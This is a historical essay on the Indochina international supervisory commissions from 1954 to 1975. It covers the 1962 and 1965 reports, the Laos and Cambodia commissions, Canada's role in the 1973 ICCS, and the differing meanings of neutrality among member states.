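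Meanwhile the South had openly asked for American help, and on 9 December 1961 it told the commission that this help could end as soon as the North stopped its aggression. That month the American ship *Core* reached Saigon with 36 helicopters and 378 soldiers. According to a question in the British Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 July 1962 vol 663 cc44-5W*, 1962), the South persistently denied the commission its right to inspect from December onwards. The United States set up a military command in South Vietnam early in 1962.

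On 2 June 1962 the commission sent the British and Soviet co-chairmen a special report that blamed both sides:

| Party | Finding | Members who agreed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Brought in American troops and arms, and had a military alliance with the United States in all but name | India, Canada and Poland | Arrivals at Saigon and the new American command |
| North | Sent people and arms south for attacks on the government, and let its zone be used to support them | India and Canada | The Legal Committee's study of Saigon's complaints |

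The two findings rested on different kinds of evidence. Anyone in Saigon could see the American helicopters, and the South did not deny that it had asked for them. It argued in its defence that the North had attacked first. The case against the North came from documents that the South had supplied, and Hanoi denied everything. India and Canada nevertheless concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that the North had broken four articles in specific instances. Article 10 ordered an end to hostilities, Article 19 barred military alliances and the use of either zone to resume the war, Article 24 required each army to respect the other's territory, and Article 27 made the commanders responsible for compliance.

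Poland's delegation attached a dissent. It regarded the fighting in the South as a civil war and therefore outside the Geneva agreement. It also objected that, under the conditions in the South, any investigation would have to proceed without the accused party, which would therefore be unable to defend itself. According to Jasica, the majority promised a detailed report on its evidence but had still not published it four years later.

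Calling the conflict a civil war did not answer the charge, because the agreement forbade the North to send weapons to southerners, even though many of them had taken up arms against Diem for their own reasons. Poland's complaint about the evidence is more persuasive. The commission was asking the world to accept a finding of guilt beyond reasonable doubt that readers could not check against the Legal Committee's full report. But Jasica goes too far in claiming that nothing had been published by 1966, since Canada had published extracts in 1965.

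The majority was right on the main point. Thakur dates Hanoi's active direction of the insurgency to 1959, three years before the commission reported on it.

India issued a refutation of the Polish dissent on the same day, and both were included in the published package. India could have relied on the two votes it already had. By replying, it took public responsibility as chairman for a finding that one of the two parties and the bloc behind it were bound to reject.

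### What London and Moscow did with it

Any action on the report was up to the co-chairmen. Britain's response, a note sent to Moscow on 14 June, is in Hansard's *HC Deb 29 June 1962 vol 661 cc171-4W* (1962). The British government endorsed the report and discussed the findings against the North in detail. It covered the South's breaches in part of one sentence, added that the commission had no evidence of the South violating northern territory, and did not mention the alliance.

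The British also argued from dates that the North must have started the trouble, because the commission had mentioned complaints of northern subversion in a report on 1959, while American help had not intensified until December 1961. This argument was fair but incomplete, since the British left out the 759 extra Americans whom the commission had asked the South to send home several years earlier.

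Britain proposed a joint message asking the commission to deal quickly with the South's complaints and to consider posting mobile teams on Vietnam's borders. The two co-chairmen would also call on both sides to cooperate again. Border teams would at least have put inspectors closer to the routes that the port teams could not watch. The Soviet Union did not reply in time even to the suggestion that the two governments publish the report together on 21 June, and Britain published it alone on 25 June.

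The Soviet reply, dated 2 July, is in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 July 1962 vol 663 cc114-7W* (1962). The Soviet government supported the findings against the South, which all three members had accepted, and the Polish dissent on everything else. It was surprised that the British had overlooked the "virtual" alliance between Saigon and Washington, and it wanted the co-chairmen to tell the United States to stop sending arms and withdraw its forces.

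From the same document, therefore, the British could cite a majority that included neutral India, and the Soviets could cite a unanimous vote that included Canada, an American ally. The two governments never sent a joint message. When another MP suggested recalling the Geneva Conference, Heath refused, saying the problem would be solved if the North ended its campaign.

Neither side in Vietnam changed course. By early 1966 there were 235,000 American military personnel in the South.

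### The bombing report of February 1965

Canada hoped that the 1962 report would be the first of several. Instead, it spent years trying to get the commission to issue the Legal Committee's full report on northern subversion, according to an official study that the Canadian diplomat William Thomas Delworth wrote in 1973. In January 1965 Canada was still meeting "Indian obstruction" and had almost decided to publish the report by itself, according to the part of the study in the University of Toronto's *Seaborn Third Mission*.

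The Polish delegation wanted the commission to do as little as possible. In a Polish cable from Saigon, *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963), a diplomat reported that talks with North Vietnam's leaders and the Soviet ambassador had confirmed the need to keep to the principle of "not activating" the commission.

That changed on 7 February 1965, when American aircraft began striking targets in the North in retaliation for attacks in the South. India and Poland now wanted to issue a report quickly. Canada agreed that the bombing had happened and was dangerous, but objected to a report that covered nothing else, as if this were the only important event in Vietnam since 1962. India and Poland sent their report to the co-chairmen on 13 February, and Canada attached a minority statement that quoted from the unpublished legal report.

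The dissent was odd because Canada accepted the majority's facts and was trying to add more. The United States published a White Paper, "Aggression from the North", at about the same time, and critics accused Canada of helping to spread American propaganda. Delworth insists that the two governments had not coordinated and that each was surprised by the other's document. He was defending his own department, but his claim is believable because, by his account, Canada had been pressing for the same material to be published long before the bombing.

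Both the report and some of the reaction to it were selective. Opponents of the bombing could quote the Indian and Polish majority, while supporters of the American case could quote Canada's extracts. Britain had taken its position before either appeared. On 8 February its foreign secretary told Parliament that the American strikes had only drawn attention to an existing danger, not increased it.

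### Were the findings balanced or traded?

The 1962 report made one finding against each side, which fits two accounts of the commission equally well. A defender could say that mixed membership kept the commission honest, because Canada would notice what the North did, Poland would notice what the South did, and India would decide. A cynic could say that the members were trading, and that Canada accepted a finding against the South in return for one against the North.

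The commission's behaviour in 1965 is a better test. That August, a senior Canadian official wrote a memorandum to the foreign minister, which Delworth quotes at length in the University of Toronto's *Repurposing the Commission*. The official complained that over the past year the commission had taken "decision after decision" against the South Vietnamese and the Americans and had done very little about the North. Yet Canada had supported these decisions because the facts were clear in most cases and "in all honesty" it had to.

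If Canada had been trading votes, it should have stopped when India offered nothing in return. Instead, it kept voting against its own friends, even though this was embarrassing for a government that publicly supported American aims. These votes also affect how to read Brosnan's finding that India sided with Poland more often than with Canada. That comparison is of little use for understanding the cases on which all three agreed, and by 1965 many of those were findings against the South.

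Poland didn't trade in 1962 either. It accepted the finding against the South and dissented from the one against the North. Any bargain must have been between India and Canada, and Delworth's study offers no proof of one. He does write that Canada hoped it might have "struck a deal" with India for a balanced report in 1965, but he doubts this would have happened. He considers the 1962 report an aberration for India.

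Canada wanted to bargain over the choice of subjects. It did not ask India to deny that the Americans were bombing the North, and India could decline to issue a report on infiltration without voting that there had been none. Members who would not lie about a case could still decide which cases the commission took up, and in what order. The Ba Lang case came closest to a trade over the content of a finding, because the French ship's presence offshore did not excuse the North's treatment of the inspectors.

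The mixed membership produced some honest findings against a member's own side, at least from Canada, but the commission's overall record was not even-handed, because that depended on what India was willing to put on the agenda.

### The last years

The bombing also ended inspection in the North. Hanoi said it could no longer guarantee the teams' safety and asked the commission to withdraw them. The commission reported their departure to the co-chairmen on 27 February 1965. After that it could send inspectors only to the South, where the American build-up was so large and public that it needed little verification.

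The commission had been short of money for years, and in 1960 it had already closed four of its fourteen fixed posts, two in each zone, to cut costs. The work was also dangerous. Policy Magazine's *The Quiet Canadians*, a review of Canadian diplomats' recollections, mentions a Canadian diplomat and two servicemen who died when their plane went down, probably hit by a northern missile.

The members stayed on for reasons that had little to do with inspection. In the summer of 1965 Canadian officials considered leaving but decided against it, partly because membership gave Canada an excuse not to send troops to the war. Early in 1966 Canada suggested that the three members sound out the warring parties about peace talks, but its partners gave vague replies. One diplomat, in recollections reviewed by Policy Magazine, remarked that it is "almost impossible to kill an international organization".

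This one lasted until 1973, although the bibliography at Clemson University lists no published report from it after the one of 27 February 1965.

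## The same three members in Laos and Cambodia

India, Canada and Poland also supervised the ceasefires in Cambodia and Laos, under rules much like those in Vietnam. The Government of Canada describes teams of three or six people, drawn equally from the three countries and led by an Indian. Yet the Cambodian commission finished most of its work within two years, while the one in Laos closed in 1958, came back in 1961 and spent much of its last decade idle. The choice of members can't explain the difference, because the same three countries sat on both commissions.

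### Cambodia

The peace terms gave the commission in Cambodia an easier job. According to *Geneva Accords, Laos (1954)*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal's historical dictionary, Chinese and Vietnamese pressure secured areas inside Laos where Pathet Lao fighters could regroup. The Viet Minh's Cambodian allies got no such areas. Veterans Affairs Canada explains that they had to disband and go home, and that the Viet Minh had to leave the country. That left Cambodia with one government and no rival holding recognised territory. Unlike the Saigon government, Cambodia's had signed its own agreement, and it wanted the foreign soldiers gone.

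The commission had some 500 people, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Indochina/Cambodia (1945-1954)*. Only about 30 of the first arrivals were Canadians, and most of the rest were probably Indians, since India supplied most of the support forces for all three commissions. According to Veterans Affairs Canada, its members supervised the withdrawal of French and neighbouring forces and monitored Cambodia's first elections as a new country.

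Canadian military historians, writing for the Government of Canada, credit Canadians with ensuring the Cambodian government's cooperation. That may give them too much credit, since the commission was helping the government get rid of its enemies. The historians also call the commission's work "often-ill-defined", so it seems to have succeeded even though not all its duties were precisely described.

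After 1955 the commission in Cambodia had much less to do. *International Commission for Supervision and Control in Cambodia* (1955), a progress report from Canada's Department of External Affairs, covers only three months, while the *Sixth interim report* (1958) covers all of 1957. A former legal adviser interviewed by Lansdowne and colleagues said that by 1964 the Canadian civilians in Phnom Penh were a commissioner and two support staff.

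By then the war in Vietnam was spreading into Cambodia. The United States complained that Vietnamese communist forces used Cambodia as a sanctuary, and Cambodia complained of attacks from the South Vietnamese side. Early in 1968 the Cambodian leader, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, and an American envoy, Chester Bowles, agreed to ask the commission for help. The Harvard Crimson's *ICC*, an opinion piece from that year, called the commission "hopelessly inadequate" for the job.

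Cambodia's border with Vietnam is more than 1,000 kilometres long, and a few inspectors could at best visit a place after an incident. Cambodia could let them into a village near the border, but its permission did not bind the armies crossing the border, and a Vietnamese unit hiding in the forest had no reason to show anyone its camp.

In 1969 Cambodia asked the commission to leave. The University of Central Arkansas dates its withdrawal to 31 December.

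### The northern provinces of Laos

The agreement on Laos specified where soldiers had to go but not who would govern there. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Laos* (1954), in "The World and Japan" Database, gave French and Vietnamese troops 120 days to leave, except for up to 1,500 French trainers and 3,500 men at two French bases. In the same period, the Pathet Lao's fighters had to move into two northern provinces, Phongsaly and Sam Neua, "pending a political settlement". The government claimed the right to restore its administration in those provinces, but the Pathet Lao ran them as its own.

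The Pathet Lao did not sign the agreement. Ta Quang Buu, North Vietnam's vice-minister of defence, signed for both the Pathet Lao and the North's army, and a French general signed for the other side.

The first argument was about who had controlled the provinces when the ceasefire began on 6 August 1954. According to *Canada's Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Laos* (Dai, 1973), the Pathet Lao said that government forces had been absent since 1953. The commission's Military Committee investigated. On 7 April 1955, Canada proposed a finding that government troops had operated in parts of both provinces up to the ceasefire, and that the Pathet Lao must respect whatever territory those troops had held. The Indian chairman sympathised, but the Polish member opposed it.

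Two weeks later, the majority settled for the resolution that Poland declared invalid, which asked both sides not to send reinforcements. Canada's version would have given the government a useful legal argument, but it would not have put any officials in the districts that the Pathet Lao held.

The commission also had trouble seeing what was happening there. The agreement put two of the commission's seven fixed teams in the disputed provinces, although the Government of Canada counts only five fixed teams. As in Vietnam, mobile teams needed the local command's consent to leave the frontier areas. The Pathet Lao restricted their travel "to ensure their safety", harassed them and once surrounded a team so that it could not move. The Canadian government also estimates that detecting infiltration into Laos would have taken several thousand observers, while the commission had fewer than 100.

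### The 1957 agreements and the adjournment

The commission could keep the two sides talking, and the Government of Canada thinks it played a major part in this. In November 1957 the Lao government and the Pathet Lao signed the Vientiane agreements, which brought the Pathet Lao into a coalition cabinet, the national army and electoral politics. According to *Note on the Situation in Laos* (Engers, 1960), a memorandum that a United Nations official wrote for the secretary-general, they signed over strenuous American objections.

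The commission could now count the Pathet Lao fighters whose commanders had been keeping inspectors away. Dai cites a report by its Military Committee that the army had officially accepted about 1,500 of them and that another 4,284 had been discharged, nearly 5,800 men in total.

In May 1958 Laos held elections for some seats in its parliament. The Pathet Lao's new party and its allies won 40 per cent of the vote and about 60 per cent of the contested seats. The prime minister, Prince Souvanna Phouma, told the commission that its task was complete and asked it to disband. Canada strongly supported the request and Poland opposed it. According to Engers, India hesitated and then joined Canada.

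On 19 July the majority voted to adjourn the commission indefinitely, but the resolution allowed it to reconvene "in accordance with normal procedures" (Hansard, 1959). The Government of Canada calls this a compromise among the three heads of delegation. If so, Poland lost the vote but in exchange got the possibility that the commission would return.

The decision to adjourn seemed inconsistent with Article 39 of the 1954 agreement, which required a unanimous vote and consultation with the other two commissions before the commission could progressively reduce its activities. Poland could therefore have vetoed the closure of one inspection post, but the other two members had stopped the whole commission without Poland's consent. In January 1959, the British and Soviet co-chairmen avoided the problem by calling the adjournment a procedural decision unrelated to dissolution or Article 39. They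 also noted India's assurance that the commission kept its full legal powers.

Those powers were of little use without inspectors in Laos. The adjournment deprived the Pathet Lao of the commission's Polish member, whom Engers describes as the movement's "friend at the court". A month later, the Pathet Lao lost its place in government when a new cabinet took office without it. From December 1958 North Vietnamese troops occupied districts east of Tchépone, a town where the 1954 agreement had placed a fixed team. Engers thought Hanoi wanted to create an incident that would bring the commission back.

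He also noticed that the Lao army had not finished absorbing the Pathet Lao's soldiers. In 1959 two battalions were due to join, but one refused and escaped north. The 1,500 men in the commission's report had apparently joined only on paper, and by then no inspectors were left to follow up.

### Why it was hard to restart

India wanted the commission to return, but Hansard (1959) records that Canada did not think this would be useful. The new Lao government had a stronger reason to refuse, because accepting the commission would have meant admitting that the settlement was unfinished. The Indian diplomat who had chaired the commission when it left could not even get a visa from the government for a visit connected with a UN mediation effort.

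Britain sided with the Lao government. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1959), a minister argued that nobody could impose the commission on a sovereign state. He added that the co-chairmen could express a joint view if they agreed, which they did not, but that the member states would have to decide whether to meet. India and Poland together had enough votes to reconvene the commission, but they could not make Laos admit inspectors.

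The civil war brought the commission back to Laos after almost three years. It had stayed away because the government did not want it, but outside powers now needed it to report on a ceasefire. By the spring of 1961, Britain and the United States wanted a ceasefire before they would attend a new conference on Laos. According to Dai, Britain proposed that the conference meet as soon as the commission could report that the ceasefire was effective. The commission returned with 90 people, TIME's *Laos* reported that year.

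### Laos after 1962

The 1962 agreements called for a government of all three Lao factions (right-wing, neutralist and Pathet Lao) and ordered foreign troops out. A new rule, which Canada had opposed, required the commission's conclusions to be unanimous. The commission also needed the government's agreement to investigate, and that government now included the Pathet Lao.

Withdrawing foreign troops was a clear task, but the two sides did not do it equally. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll* reports that about 750 American advisers left promptly, while no more than 40 of 7,000 North Vietnamese soldiers ever went home. William Sullivan, an American official, said in Senate testimony cited by Dai that some 6,000 North Vietnamese soldiers were still in Laos in September 1962. The Government of Canada puts the number at over 7,000.

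These figures all come from North Vietnam's opponents, but they agree on the main point. The commission could not test them properly because the Pathet Lao restricted its travel, and tightened the restrictions whenever the commission reported North Vietnamese violations. Canada suggested surprise visits by mobile teams, but the Indian and Polish delegations obstructed the idea. The United States was also at fault, since the CIA trained Hmong tribesmen to fight in the mountains.

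The commission did carry out some investigations. Dai, for example, cites its report on an attack by North Vietnamese troops at Dong Hene in the south. But Fred Bild, a Canadian diplomat who arrived in August 1966, recalls in the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues that there were none during his posting of about a year and a half. When Canada raised reports of activity near the border, the Indian representative would reply that all three members had to agree to an investigation. India would not agree without Poland, which never did.

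The 1962 protocol required only a majority to start an investigation, so India could have voted with Canada and then asked the government for its concurrence. The government might have refused, or the Pathet Lao might have blocked the road, but in Bild's time the proposals never reached that stage.

Bild remembers 25 Canadian officers who were "bored stiff", although the official Canadian history gives a peak of 19 military personnel. He and his commissioner sent half of them home. The commission's helicopters took Indian colleagues shopping during a flood. But at the government's request, an officer from each delegation spent every night at the home of the Pathet Lao's representative in Vientiane, whom some anti-communists had tried to assassinate. The delegations could do this useful job together because they didn't have to find against anyone.

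Canada withdrew most of its people in December 1969 but kept two in Laos at the Lao government's request. When the Lao factions agreed to another ceasefire in 1973, Canada declined to supervise it. Canada left the commission on 15 June 1974.

### Comparing the three countries

Because each commission had several jobs, it is more useful to compare the jobs than the countries.

| Job | Did those who held the ground want it done? | Result |
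|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: regroup the armies, 1954–1955 | Yes, both armies | Finished on time |
| Cambodia: disband resistance forces and see foreign troops leave, 1954–1955 | Yes | Largely finished within two years |
| Laos: settle control of the northern provinces, 1955 | No | No settlement |
| Laos: bring Pathet Lao fighters into the army or send them home, 1957–1958 | Yes, at first | Nearly 5,800 men recorded, but a battalion later escaped |
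| Laos: see foreign troops leave, from 1962 | Not in Pathet Lao areas | At least 6,000 North Vietnamese stayed, by American and Canadian estimates |
| Cambodia: watch the border, 1960s | The government did, but the armies crossing it did not | Little effect |

The best comparison is within Laos, where the commission had the same members and the same 1954 rules in 1955 and 1957. The Pathet Lao blocked inspectors while it was defending its provinces. Once it had been promised seats in the cabinet, it let the commission record its soldiers' discharge, and Poland's presence on the commission did not prevent this.

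A clear task seems to have helped, but it was not enough. Counting foreign troops out of Laos in 1962 was about as clear a task as counting them out of Cambodia in 1954, but the commission in Laos failed at it. Cambodia's early success doesn't show how much clarity mattered by itself, because the commission there had both a willing government and a limited task.

These six jobs are also not independent tests, and they don't show how a different set of members would have done. North Vietnam was involved in nearly all of them, so a change of policy in Hanoi could have altered several results at once.

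The closest thing to such a test came in the autumn of 1959, when Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression and the UN Security Council sent a subcommittee with no communist member. Its members agreed on a report, which the divided commission might not have managed. The subcommittee, as quoted by Dai, found that the rebels were receiving arms, supplies and political help from North Vietnamese territory, but that the evidence "did not clearly establish" whether regular troops had crossed the border. It did not consider the districts near Tchépone, where both governments admitted that North Vietnamese troops were present, because Laos had left those districts out of its complaint.

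The host's consent also affected how each commission ended. Cambodia had one government, which could ask the commission to leave. Laos could do the same in 1958, with help from two of the three members. In Vietnam neither government could speak for the whole country, so the South stopped answering complaints and the North sent the inspectors away. The commission there lasted until 1973.

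## The four-member commission of 1973

The main Canadian contingent landed in Saigon on 29 January 1973, two days after the signing in Paris and before the International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS) had a plan for using it. Canada had promised 240 soldiers and 50 diplomats. Four delegations of that size total 1,160 people, the Government of Canada's figure for the whole commission, so Canada and Indonesia would match Hungary and Poland in numbers as well as votes. In Korea, by contrast, the Poles and Czechoslovaks had brought more than three times as many people as the Swedes and Swiss.

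The ICCS worked from the old commission's building in Saigon. It ran seven regional headquarters and 40 field teams, each with officers from all four countries. Twelve of the teams watched points of entry for restricted arms, and two more were on standby for any entry points South Vietnam might add. Officially, the teams could travel freely and had diplomatic status.

Seven separate teams handled prisoners and did well, supervising the release of more than 32,000 prisoners of war in North and South Vietnam in the first sixty days. Turcotte (2025), in *Your lads […] looked much like the reappearance of Jesus Christ*, adds 595 Americans to the Vietnamese total and argues that the commission did much better with American prisoners than its reputation suggests. Each side wanted its own soldiers back and held men whom the other side wanted. But only a small share of civilian detainees went free,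 and both Vietnamese sides tried to get as much propaganda as they could out of releasing them.

### The path of a complaint

If a South Vietnamese commander reported that northern troops had shelled his outpost, his government could ask the ICCS to investigate. A team needed all four members, so the officers in that region first had to agree to go. The Polish or Hungarian officers often decided that the South Vietnamese had caused the incident themselves and that there was nothing to investigate. According to Schreiber, these officers had no authority from their superiors to investigate, so even a willing Pole would have had to ask permission.

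In some regions the teams were not at their posts. Geoff Charlebois, the Canadian diplomat in charge at Hue, recalls in the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues that the four delegations met almost daily and mostly argued about whether to send teams out. A young Hungarian officer told him that a team could not go to its site "because there are snakes".

Teams that got permission still needed transport, and they could reach some places only by air. In late February the commission hired Air America, an airline with close links to the CIA, which flew for it under the name "ICCS Air Services". The Viet Cong, as the Canadians called the southern communist forces, would not explain their rules for flights over territory they held. Some teams went without supplies for weeks, and the team at An Loc had to fend for itself for 75 days.

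Finally, the four officers had to agree on a report. Schreiber writes that they needed unanimity on the evidence as well as the findings. Otherwise the commission could forward only their separate views.

Canadian sources give these figures for the period when Canada was a member:

| Measure | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ceasefire violations | 6,060 | 28 January–14 March |
| Reported ceasefire violations | At least 18,000 | First six months |
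| Complaints to the commission | 1,081 | Canada's membership |
| Complaints made by South Vietnam | About 1,027 (95%) | Canada's membership |
| Investigations by Canadians and Indonesians alone, Mekong Delta | About 40 | Canada's membership |
| Official reports from those investigations | None | Canada's membership |

The figure of 1,081 is best read as the number of complaints received, because the Government of Canada first calls these complaints "investigated" but then explains that the commission investigated few of them. The government also says there were few agreed reports, but gives no total.

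Even if the commission had investigated every complaint, it would have dealt with about 6 per cent of the reported violations. Reports of violations came in at roughly 130 a day until mid-March and nearly 90 a day afterwards. Over the six months the fighting caused 76,000 casualties, only 4,000 fewer than in the last six months of open war. No four-nation team could have kept up with violations on this scale, however well its members cooperated.

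### The Polish and Hungarian reasons

Canadian records of the refusals mostly make the Poles and Hungarians sound evasive or silly, but Hungarian sources show a more serious position. The Hungarian government said publicly that Saigon and Washington were wrecking the peace. Its foreign policy yearbook, *Magyar Külpolitikai Évkönyv, 1973*, lists an April statement by József Marjai, a deputy foreign minister, on the two governments' "anti-peace actions".

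The Hungarian delegation wrote more bluntly in its own papers. Vendriczki (2024), in *Egy katonai misszió tapasztalatai. Magyar katonák Vietnamban*, quotes a confidential report in which a Hungarian official describes five months on the commission as a hot and murderous political and ideological fight that had not been in vain. Parts of the Hungarian files describe the South Vietnamese government as fascist.

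Gabriel Lessard, the youngest diplomat in the Canadian delegation, thought that the two pairs of members had different ideas of objectivity. The Canadians wanted to report what the observers saw, whichever side it embarrassed. For the Poles and Hungarians, in his view, objectivity meant understanding where history was going, and anyone on the right side of history could not be guilty of breaking the agreement. A Hungarian officer might have rejected this description, but it fits the way Hungarian veterans' history is still told. Eurasia Magazine's *Important bridge between the Vietnamese and Hungarian people* (2025) describes the conflict as a "war of liberation" against the United States and the South Vietnamese regime. Someone who saw the war that way would have little reason to help one side report the other's attacks.

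The Poles and Hungarians had a point about South Vietnam. When the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, visited in March, it was clear that neither side was respecting the ceasefire, and Saigon was unlikely to complain about its own attacks. The high share of complaints from South Vietnam is therefore weak evidence of who broke the truce more often.

But if the Poles and Hungarians believed that the South had staged or provoked an incident, an investigation was their best chance to prove it. The northern side could also have filed its own complaints, with two friendly members ready to support them, yet all the other parties together made only about 54 in six months. The northern side seems to have preferred to keep inspectors away, even when they might have found in its favour.

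### The helicopter

On 7 April a commission helicopter left Hue carrying Captain Charles Laviolette of Canada, one Indonesian, two Hungarians, two Viet Cong liaison officers and a crew of three. A heat-seeking missile hit it over Viet Cong territory and killed all nine.

The Viet Cong admitted firing the missile but said the helicopter had left its agreed route. The Canadians denied that it had and asked for the commission to see the crash site, but the Viet Cong refused. The commission grounded its flights for a time and never established what had happened to its people.

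A deliberate attack on the commission seems unlikely, because two Hungarians and two of the Viet Cong's own officers were on board. But the only account of why the missile was fired came from the side that fired it, which had spent weeks refusing to clarify its rules for aircraft.

### The "open mouth policy"

Canada had anticipated much of this. Before joining, it told the Americans and others that a new commission needed a reasonable chance of being effective, full freedom of movement and a "continuing political authority", a standing body that would receive reports from the commission and its members. At the Paris conference in February, Sharp proposed that the ICCS report to the UN secretary-general, who could pass its reports to the Security Council. Both sides rejected the idea.

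So the Canadians talked to journalists instead, a practice their diplomats called the "open mouth policy". According to Schreiber, the Canadian government had decided from the outset that its delegation could publicise the commission's proceedings as it saw fit. Michel Gauvin, the head of the delegation, made full use of this freedom once it was clear that the Poles and Hungarians would block investigations.

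Manfred von Nostitz, who ran the region covering the Mekong Delta, took the policy furthest. Gauvin let him accept any request for an investigation without Polish or Hungarian approval, as long as the Indonesians came too. The Poles and Hungarians boycotted all of the roughly 40 investigations in the table, so the Canadians and Indonesians carried them out alone. Their headquarters in Saigon stopped the results from becoming official documents, so von Nostitz gave the results to the press.

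In one case, Canadians and Indonesians questioned six North Vietnamese soldiers whom the South had captured in the far south of the country. The Poles and Hungarians had dismissed the invitation as a South Vietnamese propaganda exercise. The Paris agreement let northern troops already in South Vietnam stay, so it mattered when these men had arrived. Some had come two months after the signing, and none had heard of the agreement or any ceasefire. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the main American television networks reported the findings.

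This was good evidence of a violation, and von Nostitz had insisted that no South Vietnamese soldiers be in the room. But the general who supplied the prisoners and a dead soldier's diary also briefed von Nostitz privately every Sunday. A Polish officer could have asked the prisoners how they had been treated and what they had been told to say. The Poles and Hungarians made the result easier to dismiss by staying away, which may have been part of their reason for doing so.

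American officials played down the findings. Von Nostitz believes they did not want to complicate the withdrawal of their troops, but the dates make this doubtful. The last American combat soldiers were due to leave on 29 March, and men who arrived two months after the signing could hardly have been captured and questioned by then. The officials may instead have not wanted to publicize the failure of an agreement their government had just made.

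Schreiber concludes that speaking out only undermined Canada's position with the United States and in Vietnam. That seems too harsh, because without Canada's statements the public would have heard nothing from about 40 investigations. But the statements did not make anyone keep the ceasefire, and they probably made investigations harder to start. The Poles and Hungarians could veto a report but not a press briefing, which gave them one more reason to stop a team from leaving. Nobody can say how much difference this made, because Canada claimed the right to speak from the start and there was no quieter period to compare.

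Gauvin got a better result by refusing to meet. Lessard recalls that officers from all four delegations once signed a report blaming the Provisional Revolutionary Government, apparently by mistake. The Polish and Hungarian delegations then vetoed sending it to the parties. Gauvin asked to suspend the commission's session indefinitely and said it would not resume until they found a way to deliver the report. Increasingly senior officials in Ottawa urged him to reconsider, and he was expecting an order from Sharp to give in when the Poles and Hungarians backed down.

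The tactic worked because Gauvin asked for little. The Polish and Hungarian officers had already signed the report, so their delegations only had to let it through. He could not have used the same threat to make the officers sign the next report, and his own government had nearly stopped him from using it even once.

### Sixty days at a time

Sharp had announced on 24 January that Canada would serve for sixty days and then decide whether to stay. Within a month the Canadians were convinced that the new commission was as ineffective as the old one. At the end of March, Canada still offered to stay another sixty days, with thirty more to find a replacement if nothing improved.

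Nothing did, and at the end of May Sharp announced that Canada was leaving. In the Reuters news film *CANADA* (1973), he tells reporters that a peace observation team can help only if the parties have entered into "a spirit of conciliation and accord". He adds that the Poles and Hungarians had shown by their actions that they were supporting one of the two parties.

On 28 June the Viet Cong seized two Canadian captains east of Saigon and held them for seventeen days. Canada had decided to leave a month before the seizure, although Schreiber lists it among the events that moved Ottawa to act. From May, Canada kept a warship near Vietnam in case it had to evacuate its people quickly. The whole contingent flew out of Saigon on 31 July in two Boeing 707s.

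Canada's threats to leave did not change how the commission worked, and the timing helps explain why. The historian Rhéaume argues that by joining, Canada gave the United States a chance to withdraw without completely losing face. In *Between Frustration and Success*, Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025) call the commission a partial success because it helped the Americans. A Canadian walkout in February or March, when American troops and prisoners were still on their way home, could have seriously damaged the settlement, and Canada would not risk that because it was there largely to help the Americans. Once they were out, Canada was free to leave, but its threat to do so was much weaker.

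Lessard thought Canada's presence on the commission made South Vietnam look like the only guilty party, because the commission could condemn Saigon unanimously but could hardly ever condemn Saigon's enemies. By withdrawing, Canada stopped lending credibility to a one-sided record, but it could not correct that record from outside and gave up its seat on any future investigation.

### After Canada left

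Iran, then an American ally under the Shah, took Canada's place, so the balance and the vetoes did not change. But the commission had lost the delegation that pushed hardest for investigations. The Indonesians at Hue had usually supported the Canadians, but Charlebois noticed that they themselves avoided confronting the Poles and Hungarians.

Vendriczki describes a period of transition after Canada's exit, then a second phase of work from August 1973 to April 1974. He calls the final phase, from May 1974 to May 1975, the period of inactivity. Canada's exit may have contributed to this decline, but it can't be the main cause, because the commission was already deadlocked when Canada was a member and the final phase began nine months after Canada left.

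The commission's work ended when Saigon fell to the northern side on 30 April 1975. Hungary had sent 636 people to Vietnam over three rotations. Nguyen Thi Bich Thao, a Vietnamese ambassador, told Hungarian veterans that their mission lasted until 9 May (baoquocte.vn, 2022).

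## Whether the neutral members were neutral

The 1973 commission had no neutral seat between the two sides. The earlier commissions relied on three countries that claimed to be neutral, Switzerland, Sweden and India, and each meant something different by it. Governments used the word in at least four ways:

- **Not having fought.** Under the Korean armistice, a state was neutral if its troops had stayed out of the war.
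- **Permanent neutrality.** A state commits itself in advance to stay out of every war and to treat the warring parties alike.
- **Non-alignment.** A state joins neither bloc but can take sides on a particular question. Ban (2020), in *Making Neutrality Credibly Work*, quotes the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, calling India's neutrality "not passive but dynamic".
- **Impartiality.** An inspector or delegate judges each case on the evidence, whichever side gains.

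Only impartiality is about how a delegate votes. The other three describe a state's position in the world, and a state can meet any of them and still always vote for its friends. It can also fail them and vote fairly, as Canada, a NATO member, did in 1964 and 1965 when it supported findings against South Vietnam because the facts were clear.

| Government | Kind of neutrality it relied on | What this left unsettled |
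|---|---|---|
| Poland and Czechoslovakia | Not having fought | Whether an ally of one side could find against it |
| Switzerland | Permanent neutrality and a promise of impartiality | How to vote when the other members would not be impartial |
| Sweden | A policy of staying out of alliances, with no treaty behind it | What to do when its own wishes matched Washington's |
| India | Non-alignment | Whether its views on Asian politics would affect its votes |

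### Switzerland joins despite its neutrality

The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, called the Korean mission an "unpleasant business" when the government discussed it on 16 August 1952. According to the minutes published by Zala and colleagues, he said the Swiss would be the neutrals of the United States and the United Nations, and so of one of the warring parties. He also said the Swiss were the only real neutrals and the others were just satellites. When a colleague asked whether both sides could name Switzerland in a joint declaration, Petitpierre replied that this would reopen a clause the two armies had taken far too long to settle.

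He still thought it would be hard to refuse. Switzerland had stayed out of the United Nations and had emerged from the Second World War with a reputation for being too close to Germany. It justified its neutrality partly by offering to help make peace, and now it was being asked to do so. His ministry advised the government that a refusal could call the whole armistice into question.

The ministry tried to solve the problem with an aide-mémoire, a formal written statement of its position. It went through several drafts between September 1952 and April 1953, when the Swiss legation gave it to the US State Department. The Swiss declared in it that they would act for both parties. A November draft also included a sentence saying that the four members might be able to agree only on violations by the UN side, but the Swiss envoy in Washington had it removed to avoid offending Poland and Czechoslovakia.

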